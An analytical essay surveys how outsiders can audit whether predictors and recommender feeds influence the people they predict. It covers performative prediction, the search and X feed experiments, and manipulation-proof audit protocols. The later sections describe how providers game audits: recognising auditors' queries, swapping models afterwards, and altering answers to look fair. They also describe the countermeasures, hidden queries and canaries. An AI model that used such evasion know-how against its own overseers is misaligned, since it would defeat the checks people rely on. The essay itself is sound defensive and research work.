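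Even with the right loss and the right type of model, a gap shows only that the predictor is not at a stable point. Steering is one possible reason, and the table gives two others. All figures in the table are for experienced users.

| Learner | μ | Forecast now | Share who finish | Forecasts after the next two updates | Forecast when retrained with ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.16 | 70% | 70% | 70%, 70% | 66% |
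| Steering | 0.12 | 70% | 66% | 70%, 70% | 62% |
| Retraining, just after μ fell from 0.16 | 0.12 | 70% | 66% | 66%, 65.2% | 62% |
| Retraining, fitted value multiplied by 1.25 | 0.12 | 70% | 66% | 70%, 70% | 65% |

The third learner is merely out of date. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish changes in the data that a predictor causes from changes with external causes, such as a hospital's patients getting older. In the app, μ might fall because new courses make earlier experience less useful. The retraining learner's forecasts are then wrong until it catches up. Its θ goes from 0.2 to 0.16, then 0.152, and approaches 0.15, while the steering learner stays at 0.2.

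Watching the updates works only if μ does not change again in the meantime and the developer retrains on recent data. The reviewer also has to know that an update took place, because a model the developer has stopped updating will stay at 70 percent too. If people react slowly to a new model, the reviewer may be watching them adjust rather than learning anything about the update rule. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may adjust to a new navigation system within hours, whereas borrowers can take years to adapt to a lender's model. The usual theory describes only the state that people eventually reach.

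The fourth learner's forecasts match a steering learner's much more closely. Its developer multiplies each fitted value by 1.25, perhaps because earlier forecasts had proved too cautious. When θ is 0.2, the fitted value is 0.16, and 1.25 × 0.16 = 0.2, so θ does not change. Waiting for μ to change does little to help the reviewer tell the two apart, because a retraining learner with a factor of 1/(1 − ε), which is 1.25 here, settles at the same θ as the steering learner for every value of μ. Their forecasts could differ before they settle, but to use that difference the reviewer would need to know how fast each learner adapts.

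To tell these two apart, someone has to rerun both learning algorithms in a setting where forecasts don't affect people, so that ε is 0. The steering learner then gains nothing by exaggerating and arrives at 0.12, while the other still multiplies by 1.25 and arrives at 0.15. This requires training access, and the reviewer has to be sure that the test setting removes the influence.

The result also depends on where the factor came from. A developer who tried several factors on live users and kept the one with the lowest error once behaviour had settled would arrive at exactly 1.25. The steering would then come from an outer loop, the comparison of versions, although each round of training is ordinary. If the rerun includes that comparison, it will select a factor of 1 and give 0.12, as the steering learner does. If it includes only the training code with the factor written in, it will give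 0.15, and the reviewer may conclude that nothing in the process rewards influence.

All of this is much easier in theory, where ε is given. In practice, a reviewer would need to know how the data respond to different predictors. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has measured this by deploying a series of models in the real world. Such a study would be expensive and sometimes unethical, and it would cover only the models that were deployed. Most experiments in this research area use invented responses, sometimes added to real datasets.

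### Forecasts that match the outcomes

If there is no gap, the reviewer knows that the predictor fits its own data, but not whether it influences people. In the world where μ is 0.16, the retraining app is perfectly calibrated, so events to which it gives a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. But the forecast itself causes four of those 70 percentage points.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a learner can efficiently find calibrated forecasts however its predictions influence the outcomes, as long as the outcomes stay within fixed bounds and the predictions do not affect the features. The forecasts can match the outcomes on average, both overall and within many groups of people at once. An observer of the resulting data could easily believe that the predictor was simply very good and had no influence on the outcomes.

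Perdomo also gives an example in which calibration and steering lead to opposite extremes. A predictor must forecast an event without any features. If the forecast is at most 50 percent, the event's probability is one percentage point above it. If the forecast is higher, the probability is one point below it. A predictor that switches at random between 50 percent and slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated, but its squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible here. The most accurate forecasts are 0 and 100 percent. The event then happens 1 percent or 99 percent of the time, respectively, and the squared error drops to 0.01.

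The size of the gap between a predictor's forecasts and the outcomes is a poor guide to how much the predictor changes people. A reviewer would find a gap of only one percentage point for the accurate predictor, which most people would take as a sign of excellent forecasting, even though the predictor has turned a roughly even chance into a near-certainty. In the language app, the gap was four points, but steering changed the finishing rate by only one point compared with ordinary retraining.

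The developer's choice of loss function also matters. Perdomo mentions losses that reward a particular outcome, such as more people graduating, instead of accurate forecasts. A school that wants its warnings to prevent dropouts should be pleased when they turn out wrong. An outsider who assumed the predictor minimised squared error would see poor calibration and might misread the reason.

### Detecting influence in a stream of data

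A more modest aim is to find out whether a predictor's outputs are changing its data at all, before asking whether its learning algorithm benefits. Standard software for detecting drift (change in the data over time) isn't designed for this because it doesn't distinguish between causes. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) developed CheckerBoard, a method that can make that distinction.

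CheckerBoard temporarily replaces the predictor's output with a fixed pattern of predictions. A lender, for example, could divide applicants into income bands, then approve some bands and reject the others regardless of merit. After a set number of applications, called the trial length, it would switch which bands it approves and which it rejects. If approvals attract similar applicants, applications from a band should rise while the lender approves it. CheckerBoard compares the data at the start and end of each trial and tests statistically whether the changes follow the imposed predictions. External changes are unlikely to coincide with the switches, for the same reason that they seldom line up with the groups in a randomised experiment.

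Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, with 50 runs for each setting. Detection improved when the influence was stronger and when trials were longer, since longer trials give a feedback loop more time to develop. The method also worked well under most external changes. It performed poorly when sudden changes came more often than the swaps, and a slow movement of cases from one band to another could make it give the wrong result.

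When the simulated predictions had no influence, the method raised false alarms at rates between 0 and 20 percent, depending on the experiment. Gower-Winter and colleagues regard this as promising, since false alarms are a common problem in drift detection. But they had set their test's significance level at 1 percent, and a regulator would be unlikely to accuse a company based on a test with a false alarm rate as high as 20 percent.

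Two ordinary detectors served as comparisons. ADWIN, which looks for changes in the data, reliably detected all but the weakest influence from the predictor in use, though it could not have distinguished that influence from an external change. DDM, which watches for rising error, missed the influence in every test. Like the first police captain's hotspot forecasts, the self-fulfilling predictions in these tests were not revealed by rising error.

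The researchers had no real data with a known influence of this kind, so they added one artificially to three real datasets. CheckerBoard did very well on loan applications and water quality, except at the weakest setting, but failed completely on credit card fraud, where only 0.172 percent of the cases were fraudulent. Many harms that a reviewer would look for are similarly rare.

Timing is another limitation. Once a predictor has reached a stable state, it still influences the data, but the data no longer change, so there is no drift to detect. Detection became noticeably worse when even a quarter of the cases went to a predictor that was pushing the stream towards such a state. An auditor who arrives years after launch may be too late to use this method, unless the developer lets the pattern replace the predictor for long enough to disturb the stable state.

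The main problem with this test is that it requires giving people deliberately wrong predictions. Only the operator can do that, and in lending or medicine it may be unethical. A positive result would show that predictions affect the data, but not whether the learning algorithm gives the predictor credit for the effect.

### Guessing how a model was trained

A predictor's outputs can contain evidence of some facts about its training, even when nobody reacts to those outputs. In an early demonstration, *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017) tried to infer twelve properties of networks that recognise handwritten digits. These included the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training), the number of layers, and which part of a dataset the network had learned from.

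They trained 10,000 such networks with different combinations of these properties, which took 40 days of computing on a graphics processor. After removing weak networks and adding some combined ones, they used 5,000 to train a second model, the metamodel, to predict a network's properties from its answers to 100 images. They tested the metamodel on 1,000 other networks.

| Property | Chance | 100 ordinary images | 100 specially designed images |
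|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer (three options) | 33.3% | 71.8% | 79.3% |
| Batch size (three options) | 33.3% | 50.4% | 54.3% |
| Part of the dataset (seven options) | 14.3% | 90.0% | 95.6% |

These figures depend on the network giving a probability for every digit. When it gave only a ranking of the digits, the metamodel identified the optimizer 65.3 percent of the time. When it gave only its top answer, the metamodel's accuracy fell to 36.1 percent, barely better than guessing. Users of a feed see at most a ranking, and users of a chatbot usually see only text.

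The metamodel also chooses from a list that its makers wrote. Oh and colleagues trained a metamodel on networks that used two of the optimizers and tested it on networks that used the third. It still predicted the other properties well, keeping between 83 and 88.5 percent of its advantage over chance. They did not score its prediction of the optimizer, since its training data contained no examples of the right answer. A metamodel trained only on networks that used standard training methods would classify a secret, unusual method as one of the standard ones.

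To apply this to manipulation risk, auditors would have to train thousands of predictors in simulated populations that react to them, some with a steering learner and some without. Each predictor would have to closely resemble the company's system, which is difficult when that system is secret and costs millions to train. Even an excellent metamodel could not tell the two language apps apart by their forecasts, which are identical. At most it could estimate which kind of learner is more likely, based on how common each was among its training examples.

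### Traces of training data in language models

For language models, recent tests recover something closer to a training history. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use the fact that these models retain recently seen text better than text from earlier in training. A developer who suspects that someone else's chatbot derives from its model can measure the probability the chatbot assigns to each of the original training texts and check whether texts seen later in training tend to score higher.

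If the developer shuffled the texts at random, their order is independent of an unrelated model's predictions, so the developer can calculate exactly how likely a correlation is to arise by chance. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the probability that a correlation so strong would arise by chance was at most about one in a hundred million.

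Other tests are designed for cases where the investigator has only some text and cannot query the model. One needs several hundred thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Another needs only a few hundred, but the investigator must repeat the last part of the original training several times with the data in a different order.

*Stemma* (2026) also addresses whether one model descends from another, but with less access to the suspected model, which only has to return ordinary text. The investigator still needs the original model's scores for possible next tokens. The method also assumes that the provider hasn't adapted the model or its interface to recognise the test questions and change the answers, which a company with something to hide might do.

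Such tests can confirm a suspicion only if the investigator can already state it precisely. Kuditipudi and colleagues' method requires the training texts in their original order, so it cannot recover an unknown order from a chatbot's answers. A reviewer who found that a chatbot derives from a well-documented open model would learn a good deal about its early training but little about what the company did afterwards, which is usually when training on users' reactions happens.

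The statistical guarantee would not carry over directly if a reviewer used the same effect to test a predictor that keeps learning, for instance to find out whether a company trained its chatbot on last month's conversations. The guarantee depends on random shuffling, whereas a system that learns from a live stream receives its data roughly in the order people produced them. Topics and vocabulary change over time, so a model might assign higher probability to recent conversations simply because it had been trained on recent news. The reviewer would need a comparison model with equally recent knowledge that had not been trained on the conversations, as well as the dated conversations themselves, which the company holds.

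## What can outsiders measure without the developer's help?

The loan experiment needed the lender's cooperation, since only the lender decides whom to approve. With a search engine or a social feed, outsiders can rearrange what volunteers see on their own screens, or pay them to change a setting, without asking the company. Such experiments measure how strongly a predictor's outputs affect people, even when the learning algorithm is secret. It is much harder to find out from the same data whether the learning algorithm rewards that effect.

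### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a company can change its users by changing its algorithm. They designed it for competition authorities, which find it hard to say what market a free video service competes in. Performative power is

P = the largest value, over all changes f in F, of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

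U is the set of users and F is the set of changes the company could make. For each user u, z(u) is that user's current data, and z_f(u) is what the data would be after change f. The investigator chooses which data to look at and how to measure the distance between two values. E is the average over random outcomes.

Suppose the investigator measures how many minutes each viewer spends on cooking videos per week, and the company could make only two changes to its recommender. If one would shift viewing by 10 minutes per person on average and the other by 25, P is 25 minutes. Shifts in opposite directions do not cancel. A change that made half of the viewers watch 20 minutes more and the other half 20 minutes less would count as a shift of 20 minutes, although total viewing stayed the same.

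The formula doesn't include the objective or the training procedure. Hardt and colleagues point out that an investigator doesn't need to know what the company optimises, how it does so, or whether it succeeds. Similarly, a drug trial can show that a drug lowers blood pressure before anyone knows how it works.

For the same reason, high performative power is weak evidence of how the recommender learns. It means the company could change its users, but the recommender may be a myopic learner that gains nothing by doing so. Hardt and colleagues regard high power as a reason to investigate further and note that showing harm takes additional arguments.

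Low power would tell a reviewer more, because it limits how much a company can gain by steering people instead of just retraining on past data. If θ_learn is the model that a round of retraining produces and θ_opt is the performatively optimal one, then

PR(θ_learn) − PR(θ_opt) ≤ 4LP

PR is the performative risk, and L limits how fast the loss can change when the data change. If P is close to zero, even a perfect steering learner would gain almost nothing. This also holds for a secret algorithm, provided that F includes every model the company might deploy and z includes all the data that enter the loss.

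Outsiders can rarely show that power is low. The formula takes the largest effect of any possible change, but investigators test only a few changes. In the cooking example, an investigator who tried only the first change would learn that P is at least 10 minutes. Experiments can prove that a company has a lot of power, but a small effect might only mean that the investigator tried the wrong change.

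Hardt and colleagues derive upper limits on a company's power, but only in a simplified market where people adapt rationally to a classifier, as when video makers change their videos to rank higher. In that market, a company's power is limited by how much more people value its service than the best alternative. Two competing companies with interchangeable services can have no power, while a monopolist has the most power if it can personalise its decisions. These results give regulators a reason to look first at dominant, personalised feeds, but they don't measure the power of any real feed.

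### Rearranging search results

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for moving rival shopping comparison services down its search results while showing its own service in prominent boxes. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured a lower bound on a search engine's power to redirect clicks in this way.

Researchers wrote a browser extension that rearranges the search results page in about 40 milliseconds, before the user sees it. For each search, it randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, hid shopping boxes or advertisements, or combined a swap with hiding. It recorded which position the user clicked, but not the search terms or the websites.

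The extension recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people between September 2023 and January 2024. The researchers excluded each person's first four days, when people might behave differently because they knew they were in a study, which left 45,625 clicks. Almost 99 percent of the clicks were on Google.

| Change on Google | Share of its clicks that the result lost |
|---|---|
| First result moved down one place | 44% |
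| First result moved down two places | More than 50% |
| Second result moved down one place | 39% |
| First result moved down one place, with advertisements and shopping boxes added | 66% |

In the first case, the result's share of clicks fell from 43 to 24 percent. The last figure covers only the roughly 3 percent of searches for which Google normally shows a shopping box. The researchers recruited the participants personally, so the sample isn't representative, but the Commission's decision reported a similar effect in Britain when a result dropped two places.

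Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* converts the 66 percent into an estimate of Google's power over a rival shopping site. It assumes that 80 percent of the site's search visitors come from Google, that 70 percent of those arrive while the site is in one of the top two positions, and that the effect is a fifth smaller than 66 percent on average. Google could then redirect

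0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30 percent

of those visitors. The experiment supplies only the 66 percent. An investigator would have to get the other numbers from traffic data for the site in question.

Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average, so click records from any one of these arrangements would have seemed to confirm its ranking. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all of the arrangements as close to performatively stable. Only the random swaps showed how many of a result's clicks came from its position. They also gave some evidence that Google's order reflects relevance, because Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than other results did when they were moved there.

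The design assumes that rearranging one search doesn't change how the same person behaves in later ones. That is plausible for small swaps, which participants did not seem to notice during an initial test. The assumption is riskier for larger changes. A Bing experiment in the Commission's case had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the poorer results. The assumption also rules out gradual changes in habits or beliefs, which matter most for manipulation risk. Researchers have to keep the same people on the same feed for weeks to measure those changes.

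### Seven weeks on a different feed

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on X without the company's help, reported in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed the latest posts from accounts they followed. The researchers recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. The final survey had 4,965 participants, about three quarters of whom had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment.

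The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who started on the same feed but stayed on it.

| Outcome | Switched to the algorithmic feed | Switched to the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
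| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column is. But the sizes are uncertain. For the Trump investigations, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points. An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21). Neither switch measurably changed which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

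Switching the algorithm off had no effect, and a small sample doesn't explain this, because that comparison had about three times as many people as the one for switching it on. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm's influence persists. Their records of what participants saw show that it promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional news media. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in a chronological feed. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, users kept following such accounts after the algorithm was off. In the survey sample, 10.0 percent of those who left the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account, compared with 9.8 percent of those who stayed.

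But the researchers inferred that the effects last by comparing two groups of people, who may differ in other ways. They did not switch anyone to the algorithmic feed and then back. The algorithmic feed was X's default, so most users of the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it, and they may react to the algorithm more strongly than others. A direct test would switch people to the algorithmic feed for some weeks, switch them back, and survey them again months later.

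The X results have reopened the question of what Meta's 2020 experiments showed. During that year's US election, academics working with the company gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. This changed the political content they saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarization. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this doesn't show the ranking has no political influence, because the participants had already spent a long time with the algorithm, and removing it may not undo its effects. They also mention concerns about studies that depend on a platform's cooperation.

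The comparison applies only to the ranking in use while the experiment runs. If a company toned down its ranking during an election, for example, the two feeds would become more alike and the experiment would underestimate the ranking's usual influence. Researchers can't reliably correct for this without seeing the company's records of changes.

A browser extension gives researchers more control over what differs between the groups. Gauthier and colleagues describe another independent study on X that used one to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down within the algorithmic feed. This affected how users felt about the opposing party, although switching the algorithm on or off had not. Switching feeds changes many kinds of content at once, and their effects may offset one another. The effect in the reranking study can be traced to a particular kind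 of post, but that study tested the researchers' own ranking, so only the switching experiment measured the influence of X's actual algorithm.

### From changed users to a rewarded learner

X's feed changed some people's opinions, but this doesn't show that its learning algorithm gained from changing them. A myopic recommender could have promoted activists because their posts get many replies, and shifted opinions as a side effect. A recommender with a longer horizon could have promoted the same posts because people who follow activists come back more often. X's staff could also have favoured such posts by hand. Each explanation would fit the results, including the increase in use, since more engaging posts keep people on the app whether or not their opinions change.

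An outsider could at least test whether an incentive, in Krueger and colleagues' sense, is present. Researchers could pay a random half of their participants to follow several activist accounts for a month, then compare how much the two groups used X over the following year. If the first group used it more, a recommender that got more people to follow activists would raise long-term use, which would benefit the company if it measured success that way. If the groups' use did not differ, this incentive would probably be weak or absent.

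Even a clear increase wouldn't show whether the incentive is revealed to the learner. Hardt and colleagues list A/B testing as one way a company can take its own influence into account when it selects a model, but experiments on users can't show whether the company does this.

### Influence from records alone

Experiments are expensive, cover only the people who agree to take part, and can be unethical. *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) identifies when an auditor could estimate a platform's influence by observation alone. This is usually difficult because a recommender shows cooking videos to people who already watch them. If it always gives the same recommendations to people with the same history, the data contain nobody with that history who saw something else.

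Their model follows a user from week to week. What the user watches in week t is x_t, and what the platform recommends is u_t:

x_t = f(x_{t−1}) + g(u_{t−1}) + ξ_t

u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t−1})

Here f describes how viewing habits carry over, and g is the effect of the recommendations. The term ξ represents outside events, such as a rise in the price of Bitcoin that sends people to videos about cryptocurrency. The platform's reaction to viewing is h, and its reaction to its own earlier recommendations is r. Steerability is the expected change in viewing if the platform recommends u′ instead of u, which in this model is g(u′) − g(u).

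Cheng and colleagues prove that an auditor can determine this quantity if outside events disturb viewing in two successive weeks and the platform's recommendations respond to those disturbances. The auditor compares users who watched the same amount of cryptocurrency content this week but different amounts last week. Because of r, their recommendations still differ, so the auditor can see whether they watch different things next week. This week's disturbance is needed so that every level of viewing includes users with different recommendations. With only one disturbance and a platform that follows a fixed rule, users at the same level of viewing may all get the same recommendations, which leaves the auditor nothing to compare.

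The comparison is valid only if last week's viewing affects next week's only through this week's viewing and recommendations. Someone who watched cryptocurrency videos all last week but was busy this week may still be interested in them, and the method would attribute the effect of that interest to the platform. Cheng and colleagues suggest adding long-term habits to x to avoid this, but an auditor trying to find out whether tastes change slowly may not know which habits to include. The model also assumes that the effects of habits and recommendations add up.

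Cheng and colleagues say that an auditor who knows enough about the platform can check whether its recommendations respond in the required way. An outsider who lacks that knowledge because the platform keeps it secret has to assume that they do.

The researchers tested the approach on simulated data and on avocado sales in the United States from 2015 to 2018, with price standing in for the platform's action and the amount sold for viewing. When they accounted for only the most recent sales, they found comparable cases at both high and low prices. When they accounted for nine earlier periods, about 26 percent of the data had no comparable case at a high price. Estimation is therefore much easier if behavior depends only on the recent past, but avocado sales can't show whether that is true of people watching a video app.

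### Test accounts and donated histories

Outsiders can also observe how a system responds to different users by creating automated accounts that are identical except for one feature. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search (2017)* used this method on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. One test ran four automated browsers per search engine, which differed in whether they were logged in and whether they kept cookies. The paper compared results using the Jaccard index, which is the number of results two lists share divided by the number of distinct results across both. Location changed the results on Google and Bing. Browser type did not affect results on any of the three search engines, and cookies affected them on Bing but not on Google.

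This identifies some of the information that a system uses, but not how it learns. For example, if a new account watches only cooking videos and soon sees little else, that doesn't show that the recommender has learned. A trained model whose parameters never change can produce the same feed, because the account's recent views are part of its input.

To detect a change in the model itself, a researcher could run the same script on fresh accounts a month later, using several accounts each time to measure how much feeds vary between accounts. If the feeds differ more between months than within a month, the company may have updated its model, but new videos or changes in what other users like could also be responsible. Repeating the test many times might give some idea of the update schedule, but it would not show which earlier recommendations get credit when the model changes. Because a script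 has no tastes, the test also can't show whether the system would gain by changing a person's tastes.

Stravato Emes (2026) reports in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See* that differences in account settings, session length or the first videos watched can lead researchers to materially different conclusions about the same platform. A platform may also treat test accounts differently from real ones.

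Users in the European Union can ask a platform for the data it holds about them and donate it to researchers. With a donated TikTok history, a researcher could estimate how much of the feed follows from past engagement. They might count the recommended videos that resemble ones the user had already liked, then subtract the number expected by chance, based on other users' feeds. The result would show roughly how strongly the current model relies on a person's history, but not whether the company trains the model to make people's future behaviour more predictable.

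The TikTok files are hard to use in practice. Stravato Emes describes a "links-only problem": users receive lists of links with times, but not the videos or the information needed to interpret them. Once a link has expired, nobody can tell what the user watched. Even a complete list wouldn't show whether someone who saw a series of videos about body image late at night was looking for them or had been drawn in by the feed.

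Platforms also offer researchers official interfaces for downloading data, but these have large gaps. According to the studies Stravato Emes summarises, they leave out about half of the content users see on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's For You feed. Some filter out up to 83 percent of the accompanying information that the web version transmits. Between 17.7 and 23.3 percent of posts become inaccessible within weeks, and Meta and TikTok require researchers to delete their copies of content the platforms later remove.

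A gap of this size can change the answer to a simple question, such as what share of a TikTok feed matches the user's past likes. Suppose a quarter of the feed is missing from a researcher's data, and 40 percent of the videos that remain are matches. The share for the whole feed could be anywhere from 30 percent, if none of the missing videos match, to 55 percent, if all of them do. A larger sample of users would not narrow that range.

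Platform changes are a problem for longer studies because a finding may no longer hold months later. In one audit of TikTok's legal compliance, the auditors could not verify whether the company had modified its system during the evaluation period. Enforcement proceedings take one to three years, so the recommender the researchers studied may no longer exist by the time a case ends.

Stravato Emes proposes collecting brief, frequent reports from users about how they feel, alongside records of what they saw. The reports could capture effects that platform logs don't contain, such as distress that grows over several days of viewing. On their own, they would not show what caused the distress, since people who already feel bad may also watch for longer. Researchers could address this by randomly assigning people to feeds, as in the experiment on X, and collecting the reports during the experiment.

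## How can a reviewer know that the system tested is the system in use?

Reviewers test a predictor on particular days with particular queries, then draw conclusions about the predictions other people get on other days. Those conclusions can be wrong if the developer handles auditors' queries differently from users' queries, or if the system has kept learning since the test.

A test can lose its value once a company knows how it is being tested, as a dispute over scam advertisements shows. Meta's Ad Library is a public database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to internal documents described in *‘Not findable’* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by Malay Mail, Meta realised that Japanese regulators were searching the library to judge how well it dealt with scams. It then focused part of its clean-up on the advertisements those searches would find. One memo reported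 that the number found had dropped to zero for four days. A former Meta fraud investigator called the practice "regulatory theatre". Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that removing scam advertisements from the library is not misleading, because the company also removes them from its platforms. He added that user reports of scams had halved in a year.

Both descriptions can be accurate, because the company did delete scams, but the regulators' searches no longer gave them a fair sample of what users saw. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), the European Commission preliminarily found in December 2026 that Meta had done too little against scam advertisements in the EU, a finding Meta rejects.

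A system can also change during a study without any intent to mislead. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites the scam-advertising case and Meta's 2020 experiments, during which Facebook's algorithm changed without notice.

### Holding a developer to its answers

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, asked what an auditor can guarantee if the company may replace its model after the audit. Suppose a regulator wants to know the difference between a lender's approval rates for men and women. The regulator sends a set S of test applications to the lender's model h and calculates an estimate, m, of the difference. Yan and Zhang make two assumptions:

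- The regulator knows the model class H, which is the family of models the lender chooses from, such as all linear classifiers.
- The lender may switch to another model in H, but only to one that gives the same answers on S. The regulator could repeat the old queries and would notice any other change.

If μ(h′) is the true difference under a model h′, the audit is manipulation-proof to within ε when

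|μ(h′) − m| ≤ ε for every h′ in H that agrees with h on S

The estimate then stays accurate whichever permitted model the lender adopts.

For example, a lender might rank 1,000 applicants by income and approve everyone above a cut-off. There are 1,001 possible cut-offs, counting those that approve everyone or no one. The regulator can find the right one in ten queries by halving the range each time, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. After that, the lender can't change any decision without contradicting an answer it has already given.

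A random sample doesn't offer the same protection. Yan and Zhang describe a model class that can give any combination of answers for one group of people. If the auditor queries a random half of the group, the estimated disparity is accurate for the current model. But the company can then change the model's answers for the other half, shifting the disparity by up to 50 percentage points.

The paper's best procedure for choosing queries takes too much computing to be practical. Its faster alternative requires the auditor to train models from the company's class repeatedly, and was tested only on linear models and small datasets.

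### Models flexible enough to fit any data

The cut-off example works because each answer helps a reviewer infer how other applicants are treated. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, examined model classes that can produce any pattern of answers. A reviewer who sees how such a model treats one applicant learns nothing about how it could treat another.

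They proved that, for these classes, no way of choosing queries gives better protection than random sampling. The difference in approval rates can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, a range of width 2. After the audit, the permitted models still cover a range of width

2 − (share of men queried + share of women queried)

If the regulator queries 10 percent of each group, the remaining width is 1.8. An auditor who does not know the model class is left with the same width, because any pattern of answers is then possible.

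Few real models can fit every possible pattern. Godinot and colleagues therefore extended the result to models that can fit any training set up to a certain size and still predict well on other cases. Many large modern models seem to have this ability, so their answers in an audit may place few limits on what a later version does on other inputs.

The experiments were on a much smaller scale than a commercial recommender. Godinot and colleagues tested linear models, perceptrons (simple neural networks), decision trees and boosted trees on three tabular datasets, with the auditor querying 10 percent of the cases. The audit constrained more flexible model classes less. On two of the datasets, the most flexible classes came close to the maximum width of 2. Simple models remained easy to audit on the larger datasets.

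A random audit of a few hundred or a few thousand cases still gives a good estimate if the developer answers honestly and does not change the model. The proof shows only that the estimate is not guaranteed to hold after the model changes.

### What the auditor already knows

An auditor can also collect independent evidence of the correct answers. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), the auditor has a set of cases with known correct labels and checks whether the developer's answers look fair and whether they are about as accurate as a good model's. A developer that alters answers to look fair will usually make some of them less accurate, so the auditor suspects manipulation if the error rate exceeds a threshold.

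The auditor must keep this evidence private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a developer who knows exactly what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest. They also assume that an honest developer's model would pass the accuracy check, so the method raises no false alarms. Otherwise they assume the worst case for the auditor, in which the developer receives all the queries at once and can recognise them as the auditor's.

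If we further assume that every model accurate enough to pass is equally likely, the probability of catching an altered set of answers depends on how unfair the auditor's own labels are compared with the error threshold. If those labels already show equal rates for both groups, the probability is zero. It rises to one when the threshold is so tight that no perfectly fair set of answers could pass.

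In practice the threshold can't be very tight, because honest models make mistakes too. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated audits on American census data and photographs of celebrities, with between 100 and 5,000 queries, and the honest models were wrong on roughly 10 to 20 percent of cases. When the task was recognising whether someone is smiling, which is fairly easy, almost no unfairness could be hidden from a large enough audit. In the other three settings shown, some unfairness stayed hidden however many queries the auditor sent.

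Recommendations often can't be checked against a correct answer, since nobody knows which video a user ought to see. A reviewer might instead compare them with feeds donated by users. If the recommendations the developer provides for a donor's profile differ from what that donor saw on the same day, the reviewer has reason to ask why, although ordinary randomness in the feed could also explain the difference.

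### Queries the provider cannot recognise

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues proposed a protocol in August 2026 that hides from the provider which answers the auditor will use. The two sides first agree on a large set of candidate cases. The provider answers all of them and commits cryptographically to the answers. The auditor then retrieves a random selection through private information retrieval, a technique for looking up entries in a database without its owner learning which ones. To manipulate the audit, the provider would therefore have to alter answers across the whole candidate set.

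To catch alterations, the auditor includes some "canaries", which are cases whose true answers it already knows, perhaps from using the public service like any other customer. If the provider alters a of the N answers, and the auditor has k canaries, the probability that at least one canary reveals it is

1 − (1 − q × a/N)ᵏ

Here q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a canary. In an ordinary audit, N is the number of queries. With 400 queries split equally between two groups, the provider can hide a disparity of one percentage point by altering only two answers, so a handful of canaries would probably not reveal the changes.

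The table gives the calculated detection rates with 50 canaries when a provider tries to hide half of its unfairness.

| What the model predicts, and groups compared | Ordinary audit | Hidden queries |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, by race | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Hate speech, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The hate speech rates are so low because the disparity was tiny and the smaller group made up only 8 percent of the cases.

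These rates were calculated by applying the formulas to the properties of trained models, so they do not show how a real provider would behave. In the reoffending example, the provider alters 39 of 1,389 answers in the ordinary audit and 156 of 2,778 with hidden queries. The altered share doubles because the calculation assumes that the provider, unsure which answers the auditor will draw, removes its whole disparity instead of half. But the theorem gives a number of alterations that would be enough to pass reliably. Fewer might also be enough, so the advantage of hiding the queries could be smaller than the table indicates.

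The protocol takes little computing time, about an eighth of a second per retrieval from a gibibyte of stored answers. It requires a regulator that can oblige the provider to take part. Its main weakness is that the provider knows the candidate set and could treat all of those cases differently from its real users' cases. The auditor would then depend on the canaries to detect this.

The candidates must also resemble the real users. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Californian data to predict who earns more than $50,000. The true gap between the sexes in its predictions was 0.01. When they tested the model on people from other states, their estimate of the gap was off by about 0.13 on average, even though none of the answers had been falsified.

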